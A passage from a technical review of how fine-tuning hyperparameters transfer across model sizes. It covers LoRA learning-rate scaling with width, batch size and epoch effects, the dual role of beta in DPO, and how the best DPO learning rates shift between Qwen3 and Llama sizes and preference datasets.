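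A model four times as wide needs its learning rate divided by 4 raised to the exponent. This divisor is about 1.11 for Qwen, which lowers the rate by 10%, and about 2.95 for Llama, which lowers it by two-thirds. The 8B Qwen3 model is four times as wide as the 0.6B model, and the 70B Llama model is four times as wide as the 1B model.

| Source | Exponent | Divide the rate by, for 4× width |
|---|---|---|
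| 1/n argument for hidden layers | 1 | 4 |
| Tinker, Llama (LoRA and full) | 0.781 | 2.95 |
| Tinker, Qwen (LoRA and full) | 0.0775 | 1.11 |
| Baseten, Llama, full fine-tuning | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.97) | 1.0 (1.0 to 3.8) |
| Baseten, Qwen, full fine-tuning | 0.27 (0.00 to 0.75) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.8) |
| Baseten, LoRA, both families | not distinguishable from 0 | about 1 |

The Tinker and Baseten results are consistent for full fine-tuning, because both Tinker exponents lie inside Baseten's intervals. They conflict on LoRA for Llama models. For the 8B Llama model, the Tinker formula gives a LoRA learning rate of about 2.9e-4, while Baseten recommends 1e-3, about 3.5 times as high.

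Several differences between the experiments could explain part of this, including how the learning rate changed during training. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), which describes how Thinking Machines fitted its formula, used a constant rate. Baseten's runs lowered the rate gradually until the end of training (cosine decay), so a run that peaked at 1e-3 spent much of its time well below that rate. When Baseten tried constant rates on the 8B Qwen model, 1e-3 did worse than the same peak with decay in all six comparisons, by 0.045 nats on average. At 1e-4, the constant rate did better than decay. Both results suggest that the best constant rate is lower than the best peak rate with decay.

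Run length also matters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning in longer runs, but perhaps 15 times in runs of fewer than about 100 steps. Baseten's sweep of learning rates and batch sizes used runs of 78 to 625 steps and found a ratio of 33. The learning rates it tried were about threefold apart, so a ratio of 33 is only one grid step from a ratio of 10.

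These differences affect the overall level of the learning rate more than how it changes with width. The range of models matters more for measuring the change with width. Baseten's Llama models run from 1B to 8B, but their width only doubles. Tinker's Llama exponent implies that the best rate should fall by a factor of 1.7 over that range, which is about half a step in Baseten's grid, so the sweep could easily miss it. Thinking Machines fitted 14 Llama and Qwen models, but all on one dataset, Tulu 3, and it published no uncertainty for its exponents.

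A little independent evidence suggests that the best learning rate is lower for larger Llama models. The Tulu 2 team halved its learning rate for full fine-tuning at 70B. The 70B model is twice as wide as the 7B model, so Tinker's exponent predicts a cut by a factor of 1.7. But two settings chosen by one team are weak evidence, and they concern only full fine-tuning.

Theory doesn't show which of the two formulas is right either. Thinking Machines tried to derive the ratio of the best LoRA learning rate to the best full fine-tuning rate and got hidden size divided by 2α. With α = 32, that is 16 at a width of 1,024 and 64 at a width of 4,096. If the best full fine-tuning rate fell in inverse proportion to width, the best LoRA rate would be the same at every width, as Baseten found. But Thinking Machines measured a ratio of about 10 regardless of the model, and said it had no adequate explanation.

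Both formulas may be accurate enough for their purpose. Thinking Machines reports that its recommended rates raised the loss by less than 0.5% compared with full sweeps. (It calls this regret, but the figure is a percentage of the lowest loss, so it isn't comparable with transfer regret.) At a typical loss of about 0.7 nats, 0.5% is 0.0035 nats. Baseten found that using one family's formula on the other raised the loss by at most 0.004 nats compared with using that family's own formula. When the loss is this flat near its minimum, quite different exponents can fit almost equally well.

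Both companies also have a commercial interest in simple rules, because customers who can skip a sweep can train models more cheaply and easily. *Practical LoRA Research* (Kirkby and O'Neill, 2025), written by two Baseten researchers, describes fine-tuning as "core to what we do". Neither company has much reason to look hard for cases where its default fails, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

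The Llama exponent is the more worrying one for comparing methods. If it is right, copying a small model's rate to a Llama model four times as wide makes the rate 2.95 times too high, or 0.47 decades. With the sensitivities of 5 and 10 in the earlier worked example, that error would reverse any lead smaller than about 1.1 points. With the Qwen exponent, it would reverse only leads smaller than about 0.01 points.

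Comparisons between LoRA runs also need to account for the rank and the multiplier on BA. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that when the multiplier stays fixed, the best learning rate falls as the rank increases. With the usual α/r multiplier, Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. If a study raised the rank on larger models and kept the multiplier fixed, it would find a lower best rate at larger sizes even if size itself had no effect. Rankings of LoRA variants depend on the same choices, and a later section covers them with other methods whose order changed after retuning.

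### Batch size

Every run in Baseten's sweep covered the same 5,000 examples, so smaller batches took more optimizer steps (625 at a batch size of 8, 78 at 64) and reached a lower validation loss. The researchers therefore didn't recommend a single best batch size. They found that an epoch took nearly the same time at every batch size and that memory limited how large a batch could be.

The best learning rate hardly depended on batch size. It rose by about 17% for each doubling of the batch on the smaller Qwen models and not at all on Llama. From a batch size of 8 to 64, it therefore rose by a factor of at most 1.6, compared with 2.8 under the square-root rule from pretraining. Thinking Machines also warns that the square-root rule doesn't always hold in fine-tuning. It suggests batches of about 128 and at least 100 steps, preferably 1,000 or more, but says it isn't confident in its advice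 on batch size. In Baseten's sweep of learning rates and batch sizes, no run reached 1,000 steps.

Lee and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on Qwen3-0.6B for mathematical reasoning. Their results show why batch size can matter even when the best learning rate stays the same.

| Learning rate | Score, batch of 16 | Score, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1e-5 | 38.9 | 29.5 |
| 6.3e-4 (best tested) | 49.1 | 49.0 |
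| 3.6e-3 | 26.6 | 43.9 |

At the best learning rate, the two batch sizes performed equally well. When the rate was far too low, the smaller batch scored more than 9 points higher because it took more steps. When the rate was too high, the larger batch scored 17 points higher, though the small-batch score varied enormously between runs. An experimenter who compared batch sizes at a copied learning rate could therefore find either one better.

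An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion from Baseten's about batch size. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned four models from 3B to 7B and recommended very large batches. With batches of 128, 3,840 and 7,680, a 7B Granite model from IBM scored 0.516, 0.526 and 0.529 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 6.41, 6.77 and 6.83 on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of 10.

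The two studies set the amount of training differently. Baseten fixed the number of examples, so smaller batches got more steps. Pareja and colleagues used more data for larger batches. Their model trained with a batch of 128 reached its best MMLU score after 2.1 million examples, and the one with a batch of 7,680 did so after 8.9 million. They say they ran each experiment for about the same number of steps, but these example counts work out to roughly 16,400 steps for the small batch and 1,160 for the large one.

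The learning rate was also 2e-5 for every batch size. If the square-root rule held, a rate of 2e-5 at a batch size of 3,840 would correspond to about 3.7e-6 at a batch size of 128, so the rate for the small-batch runs would have been more than five times too high. The fixed rate could explain part of the advantage of large batches. A tuned comparison would need a separate learning-rate search for each batch size.

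Pareja and colleagues swept learning rates from 2e-5 to 1e-4 on Granite 7B, using the large-batch recipe. MT-Bench fell steadily from 6.76 at the lowest rate to 6.47 at the highest, while MMLU stayed at 0.52. Since the lowest rate tested did best, an even lower one might have done better. For Mistral 7B, they recommended 1e-6, the lowest rate on their list. The two 7B models therefore ended up with rates 20 times apart, a bigger difference than any of the formulas predicts for a fourfold change in width. Pareja and colleagues used a single seed and warned that their results might not apply to larger models.

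### Epochs

The epoch experiments in the Baseten paper suggest that a smaller model can overfit faster than larger ones, although larger models have more capacity to memorize their training examples and so might be expected to need fewer epochs and overfit sooner. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and two 8B models, Qwen3 and Llama, for 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs on the same 5,000 examples. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks after eight epochs. The 1.7B model reached a low loss early, but its loss then climbed faster than that of the 8B models. The researchers suggested that the smaller model had learned what it could from the data sooner.

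This is evidence about overfitting but not directly about memorization, because they didn't measure how many training examples the models could reproduce. It also covers only a 1.7B model and two 8B models. They left a 32B run to future work because its final evaluation needed more memory than one device had.

The best number of epochs also depended on which score was used. Graders' ratings on the trained task held steady or improved through eight epochs, even as validation loss got worse, but the models became worse at following general instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the support dataset, and 0.34 after eight. An experimenter who cared only about the trained task might choose eight epochs, but one who wanted a general assistant would stop much earlier.

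In all 12 comparisons with the same total number of examples processed, training on 10,000 fresh examples gave a lower loss than repeated passes over 5,000, by 16% on average. Raising the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss by about 20% on the leasing data and 8% on the security data, and these reductions were similar for the 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen models.

Two epochs may have worked best partly because the researchers tuned the learning rate on one-epoch runs and then reused it for runs of up to eight epochs. Pretraining results suggest that longer runs need lower peak rates, so the rate may have been too high for the longer runs. In a single test, they trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs at a constant rate. The validation loss was nearly the same as with a decaying rate, but IFEval was 0.15 instead of 0.39. The damage from extra epochs therefore depends on the learning rate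 as well as on repetition. The researchers didn't tune the rate separately for each number of epochs, so their experiments can't show whether small and large models would still overfit at different speeds with tuned rates.

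## What does beta control in preference optimization?

DPO has a hyperparameter, beta, that supervised fine-tuning lacks, and researchers disagree about whether raising it keeps the model closer to the reference model or moves it further away. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident false answers, takes the usual view that beta is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model, so a smaller beta lets the model drift further. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate beta for each training pair, takes the opposite view, that larger betas enforce stronger updates and smaller ones keep the model near the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that beta has two effects, and each view describes one of them.

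### The DPO loss

The DPO loss depends on a single number for each training pair, the preference margin Δ:

Δ = log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it. The two models start out identical, so Δ starts at 0. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, Δ is 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6. Margins can reach the hundreds, because small changes in the probability of each token multiply over a long answer. The loss is

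loss = −log σ(βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives this loss from the RL objective, in which beta is the KL coefficient. The model that maximizes reward r minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt therefore equals βΔ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices, a judge picks the first answer with probability σ(difference in reward), which is σ(βΔ). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

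The usual interpretation of beta comes from the minimum of this loss. If 73% of judges prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when βΔ = 1, since σ(1) is about 0.73. That is a margin of 100 at a beta of 0.01 but only 10 at a beta of 0.1, so a lower beta puts the model that minimizes the loss further from the reference. But most preference datasets record only one choice per pair, and the loss for such a pair keeps falling as its margin grows. No finite margin minimizes it, so how far the model moves from the reference depends on when training stops.

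Beta also depends on the data. Kruzhilov points out that the standard derivation fixes the amount of noise in the judges' choices. If the noise has scale s, the beta in the loss is the KL coefficient divided by s, and the two can't be estimated separately from preference data. A beta that suits one dataset may therefore be wrong for a noisier one, even in theory.

### Beta appears twice in the gradient

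The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is

d(loss)/dΔ = −β × σ(−βΔ)

Beta affects how strongly each preference pair changes the model during training. It multiplies the pair's whole gradient, and it also appears inside the sigmoid, where it controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

| Margin Δ | Push at β = 0.01 | Push at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 |
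| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.00067 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.0000045 |

At a margin of zero, the higher beta gives a gradient on the margin ten times as large, consistent with *SP^2DPO*. At a margin of 100, its gradient is about 1/600 as large, which fits the usual reading of beta.

The factor of beta in front of the gradient matters most with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient. At the start of training, halving beta has exactly the same effect on an SGD step as halving the learning rate. Rafailov and colleagues included this factor in their gradient formula, but described beta as controlling how far the model may deviate from the reference.

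Kruzhilov tested whether the initial gradient scales with beta by training LoRA adapters on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with HelpSteer3, a set of about 36,000 preference pairs from Nvidia. The runs used SGD with a learning rate of 2e-4 and a batch size of 24, with five seeds for each of four betas from 0.0005 to 0.01. The average initial gradient divided by beta stayed constant to within about 2% over this twentyfold range.

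### Where training stops

To predict how far the model moves, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively ends once the push falls below some tolerance τ. This one number stands in for random noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β × σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ

At the start of training the push is β/2. If beta is at most 2τ, the push is already below the tolerance and the model never gets going. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Just above it, raising beta increases the final margin. The margin peaks at a beta of about 4.6τ, then declines, because a high beta makes the push fade early. (The peak comes from setting the derivative of Δ* to zero. With v = β/τ − 1, the condition is ln v = 1 + 1/v, which gives v ≈ 3.59 and β ≈ 4.59τ.)

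With τ = 6e-4, close to the value Kruzhilov estimated for the HelpSteer3 runs, the dead zone ends at a beta of 0.0012 and the peak is near 0.0028. The table compares the formula with a denser sweep under the same settings, in which most betas had two to five seeds and the highest beta had one. The KL figures are per token.

| Beta | Margin from formula | Measured mean margin | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|
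| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0028 | 464 | 152 (at 0.0025 and 0.003) | about 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

Lowering beta from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the KL from 0.54 to 0.83, which fits the usual reading that a lower beta lets the model drift further. Lowering it again to 0.0005 reduced the KL by a factor of about 20, which contradicts that reading.

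The formula matches the shape of the measured curve, but its margins around the peak are about three times the measured means, because it gives the upper limit for a single pair and the measurements average over many pairs. The location of the peak isn't an independent prediction either, since Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep. The dead zone also lacks a sharp edge. At a beta of 0.001, where the formula predicts no movement, the model moved further from its reference than it did at 0.02.

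Betas in common use, from about 0.01 to 0.1, lie above the peak in this experiment, so the usual reading of beta holds there. Rafailov and colleagues used betas from 0.05 to 5 to trace the trade-off between reward and KL. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), which trains a model to tell human text from machine text, gives independent evidence of the decline. On the training set, the gap between the model's scores for the two kinds of text was 17.6 at a beta of 0.05, under 3 by 0.30, and close to zero at higher values.

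### How much AdamW hides

Most post-training uses Adam or AdamW, whose division by recent gradient size cancels any factor common to every gradient, including beta. The cancellation fails only when gradients are so small that epsilon, which Adam adds to the divisor, dominates. Kruzhilov writes the step as

step = −learning rate × m / (√v + ε/β)

where m and v are Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square, with beta divided out, and ε is epsilon. Beta matters here only through ε/β. The step falls to half its normal size when beta equals ε/√v.

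For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, with epsilon at its default of 1e-8, Kruzhilov estimates that this threshold falls from about 6.5e-7 at the start of training to 4.4e-8 by the end, as the gradients grow. A beta of 0.01 is about 15,000 times the starting threshold. Raising epsilon raises the threshold in proportion, and gradient clipping can raise it too, but neither is likely to raise it as far as 0.01. In AdamW runs on the same data, the model hardly changed at betas of 1e-6 and below, but it learned clearly at 1e-3.

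The dead zone and the peak near 0.0028 are specific to SGD and should not appear in an ordinary AdamW run. With AdamW at normal betas, the factor in front of the gradient cancels out, leaving only beta's effect inside the sigmoid.

Beta and learning rate interact. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), which used DPO to teach mathematical reasoning, found that a higher beta made training more stable and often allowed a higher learning rate. But higher betas seemed to limit the model's peak accuracy, even with tuned learning rates. SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, showed a similar pattern. A run with a beta of 10 collapsed later than one with a beta of 2, but its peak accuracy was slightly lower.

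### What this means for comparisons

Sweeping beta at one learning rate doesn't isolate the effect of beta. With SGD, changing beta also changes the size of the steps. With AdamW, the steps stay about the same size, but the best learning rate may differ between betas, so the sweep favors the betas that suit the fixed rate. *The Alignment Paradox* trained a 7B Mistral model at betas of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 under otherwise identical conditions. Confident false answers became more common as beta fell, reaching 7.6% of 22,267 questions at 0.05. These results come from a single learning rate, and a lower rate at a beta of 0.05 might have removed some of the difference.

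The same learning rate and beta can also give a different tolerance τ at another model size. Kruzhilov didn't vary model size, so this is an inference from the formulas. The tolerance equals a noise level divided by (learning rate × g²), where g measures how strongly the margin responds to parameter changes. If a larger model has half the g² and the experimenter keeps the same learning rate and beta, τ doubles.

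| | Margin at β = 0.002 | Margin at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 6e-4 | 424 | 275 |
| τ = 1.2e-3 | 0 | 199 |

The lower beta moves the policy further on the first model, but on the second, larger model it is in the dead zone and the higher beta moves the policy further. An experimenter who had fixed beta at 0.002 would report that DPO stops working on the larger model.

The size of this effect in practice is unknown. The noise level probably also changes with the learning rate and the model, which could cancel part of the shift. But gradients differ a lot between models. In Kruzhilov's runs, the starting gradient with beta divided out was about 26 times smaller for a 2.7B Mamba-2 model than for Qwen3-4B, although the two runs also used different data and adapters.

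A version of the problem should also arise with AdamW. While βΔ is close to 0, the sigmoid is about one half for every pair, so beta only scales the gradient, and AdamW cancels that scaling. Beta matters only once margins approach 1/β, which is 100 for a beta of 0.01 and 10 for a beta of 0.1. How far the margins grow depends on the learning rate and the model. A beta that restrains a small model could therefore have almost no effect on a large one trained with too low a learning rate. This is also an inference.

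*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives an example of choosing beta on a limited budget. The team sensibly tuned DPO's beta and learning rate together, trying six betas and four learning rates on Qwen3-0.6B. It then tested the two best configurations on an 8B model and used the winner, a beta of 0.2 and a learning rate of 5e-6, for every final run, up to 14B. But another configuration might have done better at 8B, since the team tested only two there and the best DPO settings change with model size, as the next section shows.

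### Why DPO losses are not comparable across betas

The loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product. A beta of 0.01 with a margin of 100 and a beta of 0.02 with a margin of 50 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has moved twice as far.

Kruzhilov produced this situation with real models by training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD, using two configurations with the same product of beta and learning rate. The results are averages over four seeds after six epochs. The win rate is measured against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2 and adjusted for answer length.

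| | β = 0.01, rate 1e-3 | β = 0.02, rate 5e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |

These runs have nearly equal losses, so choosing by loss would miss the 14-point difference in their win rates. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair had nearly equal losses but a tenfold difference in KL. However, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, validation losses differed by up to 0.03 even though the products matched.

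Comparing runs with different betas by their DPO loss can also rank them in the wrong order. Before training, the loss equals ln 2, about 0.693, at any beta, and a very small beta keeps it near that value however much the model changes. In one set of AdamW runs, the model with the highest beta, 0.015, had the lowest validation DPO loss even though it separated preferred from rejected answers least.

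Researchers can avoid this by scoring every run with the same beta, regardless of the beta used in training. Kruzhilov uses a beta of 1. Mahadik and colleagues instead ranked learning rates separately within each beta. Both methods make losses comparable, but the losses can still be a poor basis for choosing a model. In the table above, the model that moved further from its reference gave the worse chat answers.

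The Wolof team used validation loss to pick the best checkpoint within a run. This was a fair comparison because beta is constant within a run, but it would not have been fair to use validation loss to choose among the six betas.

### A rescaled loss, and the variants that share the problem

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by beta and subtracting a constant:

rescaled loss = (1/β) × log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

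This loss has the same minimum as DPO's, but its gradient is −σ(−βΔ), without the extra factor of beta. Every run therefore starts with a gradient of magnitude one half, whatever the value of beta. The tolerance argument then gives a final margin proportional to 1/β, with no dead zone and no peak, so beta behaves as it is usually understood to. Runs that have moved different distances also have different loss values.

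The rescaled loss changes the units of the learning rate more than it improves the method. With SGD, the rescaled loss at a learning rate of β × η takes the same steps as ordinary DPO at a rate of η. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the matching runs won 49.4% and 63.4% of comparisons, about the same as the ordinary DPO runs. On HelpSteer3, Kruzhilov found no statistically significant difference over eight pairs of runs, though a test that small could miss a modest difference. All these experiments used LoRA on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the rescaled loss makes it easier to reuse settings on larger models.

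Many methods related to DPO have the same factor of beta in their gradients, including SimPO, KTO (which learns from single answers rated good or bad), cDPO (which allows for wrong labels), TDPO (which works token by token) and β-DPO (which adjusts beta to the data). Length-normalized DPO, which the *Tulu 3* experiments used, has it too. If both answers are 300 tokens long, dividing by length turns Δ into Δ/300, so a beta of 5 acts like a beta of about 0.017 in ordinary DPO.

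IPO replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared error, (Δ − 1/(2β))². Its initial gradient is −1/β, so halving beta doubles the gradient, whereas in DPO halving beta halves it. At a shared beta of 0.1, the initial gradient has magnitude 10 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO. With SGD at the same learning rate, IPO's first steps would be 200 times as large.

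## How do the best DPO settings move with model size?

Mahadik and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this question. In their main experiment, the best DPO learning rate fell tenfold between a 0.6B and a 14B model. But the size of the fall depended on which tests they used to score the models, and there was no fall when they used a different preference dataset.

### How the sweep worked

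The study covers five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters. Each model first went through SFT on about 1.9 million examples at the same learning rate, 3e-5. DPO then ran for one epoch on 258,622 preference pairs from the Allen Institute for AI's Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset. This took about 2,031 steps with AdamW at a batch size of 128.

Each sweep varied only the learning rate and beta. Every model was trained with the same nine configurations, which combine learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The researchers then added configurations at each size, using learning rates that seemed likely to work well, for a total of 10 for each of the two smallest models and 15 to 18 for each of the others.

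The researchers scored every model on eleven tests. Seven are static tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, with fixed scoring rules. The other four are chat tests, in which a large Qwen model compares each answer with another model's. Because the tests use different scales, the researchers converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average across configurations at that model size, then averaged the results across tests.

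This conversion gives every test equal weight, even one on which the configurations barely differ. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, has only 198 questions, so one more correct answer adds half a point. If all the configurations scored within a few answers of each other, the conversion would make those small gaps count as much as large gaps on other tests.

The researchers also fixed the SFT learning rate across model sizes so that differences in SFT tuning would not confound the DPO comparison. But the best SFT rate varied with size, so some models may have started DPO from a better checkpoint than others.

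### The best configuration at each size

The table gives the best learning rate at each size. An asterisk marks a boundary optimum, at the lowest or highest rate tested.

| Model | Rates tested | Best, all eleven tests | Best, chat tests | Best, static tests | Best of the nine shared configurations, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1e-6 to 8e-6 | 4e-6 | 8e-6* | 4e-6 | 4e-6* |
| 1.7B | 1e-6 to 8e-6 | 8e-6* | 4e-6 | 8e-6* | 4e-6* |
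| 4B | 4e-7 to 8e-6 | 2e-6 | 4e-7* | 2e-6 | 2e-6 |
| 8B | 4e-7 to 4e-6 | 1e-6 | 4e-7* | 4e-6* | 1e-6* |
| 14B | 8e-8 to 4e-6 | 4e-7 | 4e-7 | 4e-6* | 1e-6* |

On all eleven tests, the best beta was 0.01 at every size. This was the lowest beta in the grid, so the results don't show whether the best beta changes with model size. It could be 0.005 for one model and 0.0005 for another, and the table would look the same. Searching lower betas might also have changed the best learning rates.

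The choice of configuration matters a lot. Mahadik and colleagues estimate that the 295-point Elo gap at 4B, mentioned earlier, means the best configuration would beat the worst in 84.5% of direct comparisons. The fully trained DPO model would beat the SFT checkpoint it started from in only 73.3%.

### Does the best learning rate fall with size?

The best rate on all eleven tests rises from 0.6B to 1.7B and then falls at each larger size. A straight line fitted to the five values, with both axes on logarithmic scales, falls by a factor of about 6.4 for each tenfold increase in parameters. With only five points, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from a rise by a factor of about 1.2 to a fall by a factor of nearly 50.

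The trend also depends on the tests. The same calculation gives a fall by a factor of about 12 on the chat tests and 1.2 on the static tests. For the static tests, one could use a learning rate of 4e-6 at both 0.6B and 14B, while the best rates for chat at those sizes differ by a factor of 20. At 8B, the best rates for the two groups of tests differ by a factor of ten.

At 14B, the best rate across all eleven tests is the same as the best rate for chat, even though seven of the tests are static. This is probably because the static tests rank the configurations in conflicting orders, so their differences partly cancel out in the average, while the chat rankings agree more and therefore affect the average more.

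Another problem is that the grids differed across model sizes. The researchers never tried a learning rate below 1e-6 on the two smallest models, or above 4e-6 on the two largest. The study therefore could not have found a best rate of 8e-6 for a 14B model, even if that was the real optimum. Comparing only the nine configurations shared by all the models avoids this problem. Among these, the best rates are 4e-6, 4e-6, 2e-6, 1e-6 and 1e-6, in order of model size.

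If model size made no difference, these five values would be equally likely to appear in any order. The best rate never rises with size in just one of the 30 distinct orders, so chance alone would produce this pattern about 3% of the time. This is fair evidence that the best rate falls with size on this dataset, but weaker evidence about how fast it falls, because four of the five values lie at the edge of the shared grid.

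Before building the grids, the same team ran 20 trials at each size, starting from different SFT checkpoints, and looked for the lowest validation loss. The best learning rates, from the smallest model to the largest, were 1.8e-5, 4.7e-5, 2.6e-5, 5.4e-6 and 4.4e-6. They also rise from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fall, which gives some support to the pattern, but the 14B rate is 11 times the best rate in the main grid. Validation loss is a poor way to choose DPO settings, as a later section explains, so these values are better evidence for the direction of the trend than for which rates to use.

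Tulu 3's developers used a DPO learning rate 2.5 times lower at 70B than at 8B. The line through the five Qwen3 values predicts a rate about 5.7 times lower over that range. Both decrease with model size, but the difference between them suggests that Mahadik and colleagues are right to warn against using their fitted trend to predict the best rate for untested sizes.

### Borrowing a configuration from another size

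The researchers also ranked the nine shared configurations at each size and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation. The models fall into two groups.

| Score | 0.6B with 1.7B | Among 4B, 8B and 14B | Between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tests | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.82 | −0.72 to −0.13 |
| All eleven tests | 0.93 | −0.02 to 0.67 | −0.78 to −0.25 |

On the chat tests, a configuration that ranks high on one of the larger models tends to rank high on the other larger models and low on the two small ones. Across all eleven tests, the agreement among the larger models mostly disappears. The 4B and 8B rankings still correlate at 0.67, but the 8B and 14B rankings have almost no correlation (−0.02).

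The negative correlations mostly reflect the fall in the best learning rate as models get larger. If beta had no effect, and small models did best at the highest learning rate in the grid while large models did best at the lowest, the rankings of the nine configurations for small and large models would be exact opposites.

Transfer regret is the performance lost by using the best settings from one model size at another. To measure it, Mahadik and colleagues took the best shared configuration at one size, as measured on all eleven tests, and scored it at another.

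| Borrowed from | Used on | Transfer regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 0 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 0.997 |
| 0.6B | 8B | 0.287 |
| 4B | 8B | 0.222 |
| 8B | 4B | 0.028 |
| 4B | 14B | 0.784 |

The researchers conclude that the distance between two model sizes doesn't predict whether settings will transfer. Using the 1.7B model's best settings at 4B was nearly the worst possible choice, while using the 0.6B model's best settings at 8B was tolerable and had much lower regret, despite the larger gap in size. This is less surprising than it looks, because the 0.6B and 1.7B models had the same best shared configuration, a learning rate of 4e-6 and a beta of 0.01, so the two regrets measure one configuration on two target models.

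Put another way, the regrets show how each larger model responded to the learning rate when beta was 0.01:

| Learning rate | Regret at 4B | Regret at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 2e-6 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 4e-6 | 0.997 | 0.287 |

At 4B, halving the best learning rate barely hurt performance, but doubling it to 4e-6 took the model from the best of the nine configurations to nearly the worst. At 8B, 4e-6 lowered performance by less than a third of the range. If larger models needed lower rates, 4e-6 should have hurt the 8B model more than the 4B model. Either the 4B model is unusually sensitive or one of the runs was unlucky, and one run per configuration isn't enough to tell which.

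The published regrets are also inconsistent. Mahadik and colleagues list the same best shared configuration for 8B and 14B, so borrowing from either should give the same regret at 4B, but they report 0.028 from 8B and 0.251 from 14B. This could have happened if they standardized the test scores over different sets of configurations in different parts of the analysis, which can change which configuration comes out best. Both figures are far below 0.997, so the main result doesn't depend on this.

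The regrets are asymmetric. Using the 8B model's best settings at 4B gave almost no regret, but using the 4B model's best settings at 8B gave a regret of 0.222. At 14B, the 4B settings gave a regret of 0.784, even though the 4B model's best rate was only twice the best shared rate at 14B. The Wolof team described earlier used a rate of 5e-6 at 14B, but on the Dolci data even 2e-6 was a poor choice at that size.

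### Llama models

The researchers repeated the nine shared configurations on three Llama models. The 1B and 3B models come from Llama 3.2 and the 8B model from Llama 3.1, so a difference between 3B and 8B could reflect the release as well as the size.

| Model | Best rate, all tests | Best rate, chat tests | Best rate, static tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2e-6 | 4e-6* | 2e-6 |
| Llama 3B | 4e-6* | 2e-6 | 4e-6* |
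| Llama 8B | 4e-6* | 1e-6* | 4e-6* |

On all eleven tests together, Llama's best learning rate rises with model size, the opposite of the Qwen3 result. On the chat tests, it falls fourfold from 1B to 8B, as it did for Qwen3. Three models and three learning rates are too few to show whether Llama follows the Qwen3 trend, especially as six of the nine values are at the edge of the grid. Still, the chat results make it more plausible that the best rate for chat falls with size in both families.

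Models of similar size from different families did not consistently share good settings. On all eleven tests, the rankings of settings for Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 1B correlated at 0.67, but those for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3B correlated at −0.67, and those for the two 8B models at −0.40. Borrowing a configuration from another 8B model might therefore give worse results than picking one at random.

### A second dataset

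The trend in the learning rate disappeared when Mahadik and colleagues replaced Dolci with UltraFeedback but kept the same SFT checkpoints, eleven tests and nine configurations. The table gives the best configuration on all eleven tests as learning rate and beta.

| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci choice on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback choice on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
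| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With UltraFeedback, the highest learning rate tested, 4e-6, was best at every size, so the true optimum could be higher and could still change with size. At 8B and 14B, the best configurations for the two datasets are at opposite corners of the grid, and each is the worst of the nine on the other dataset.

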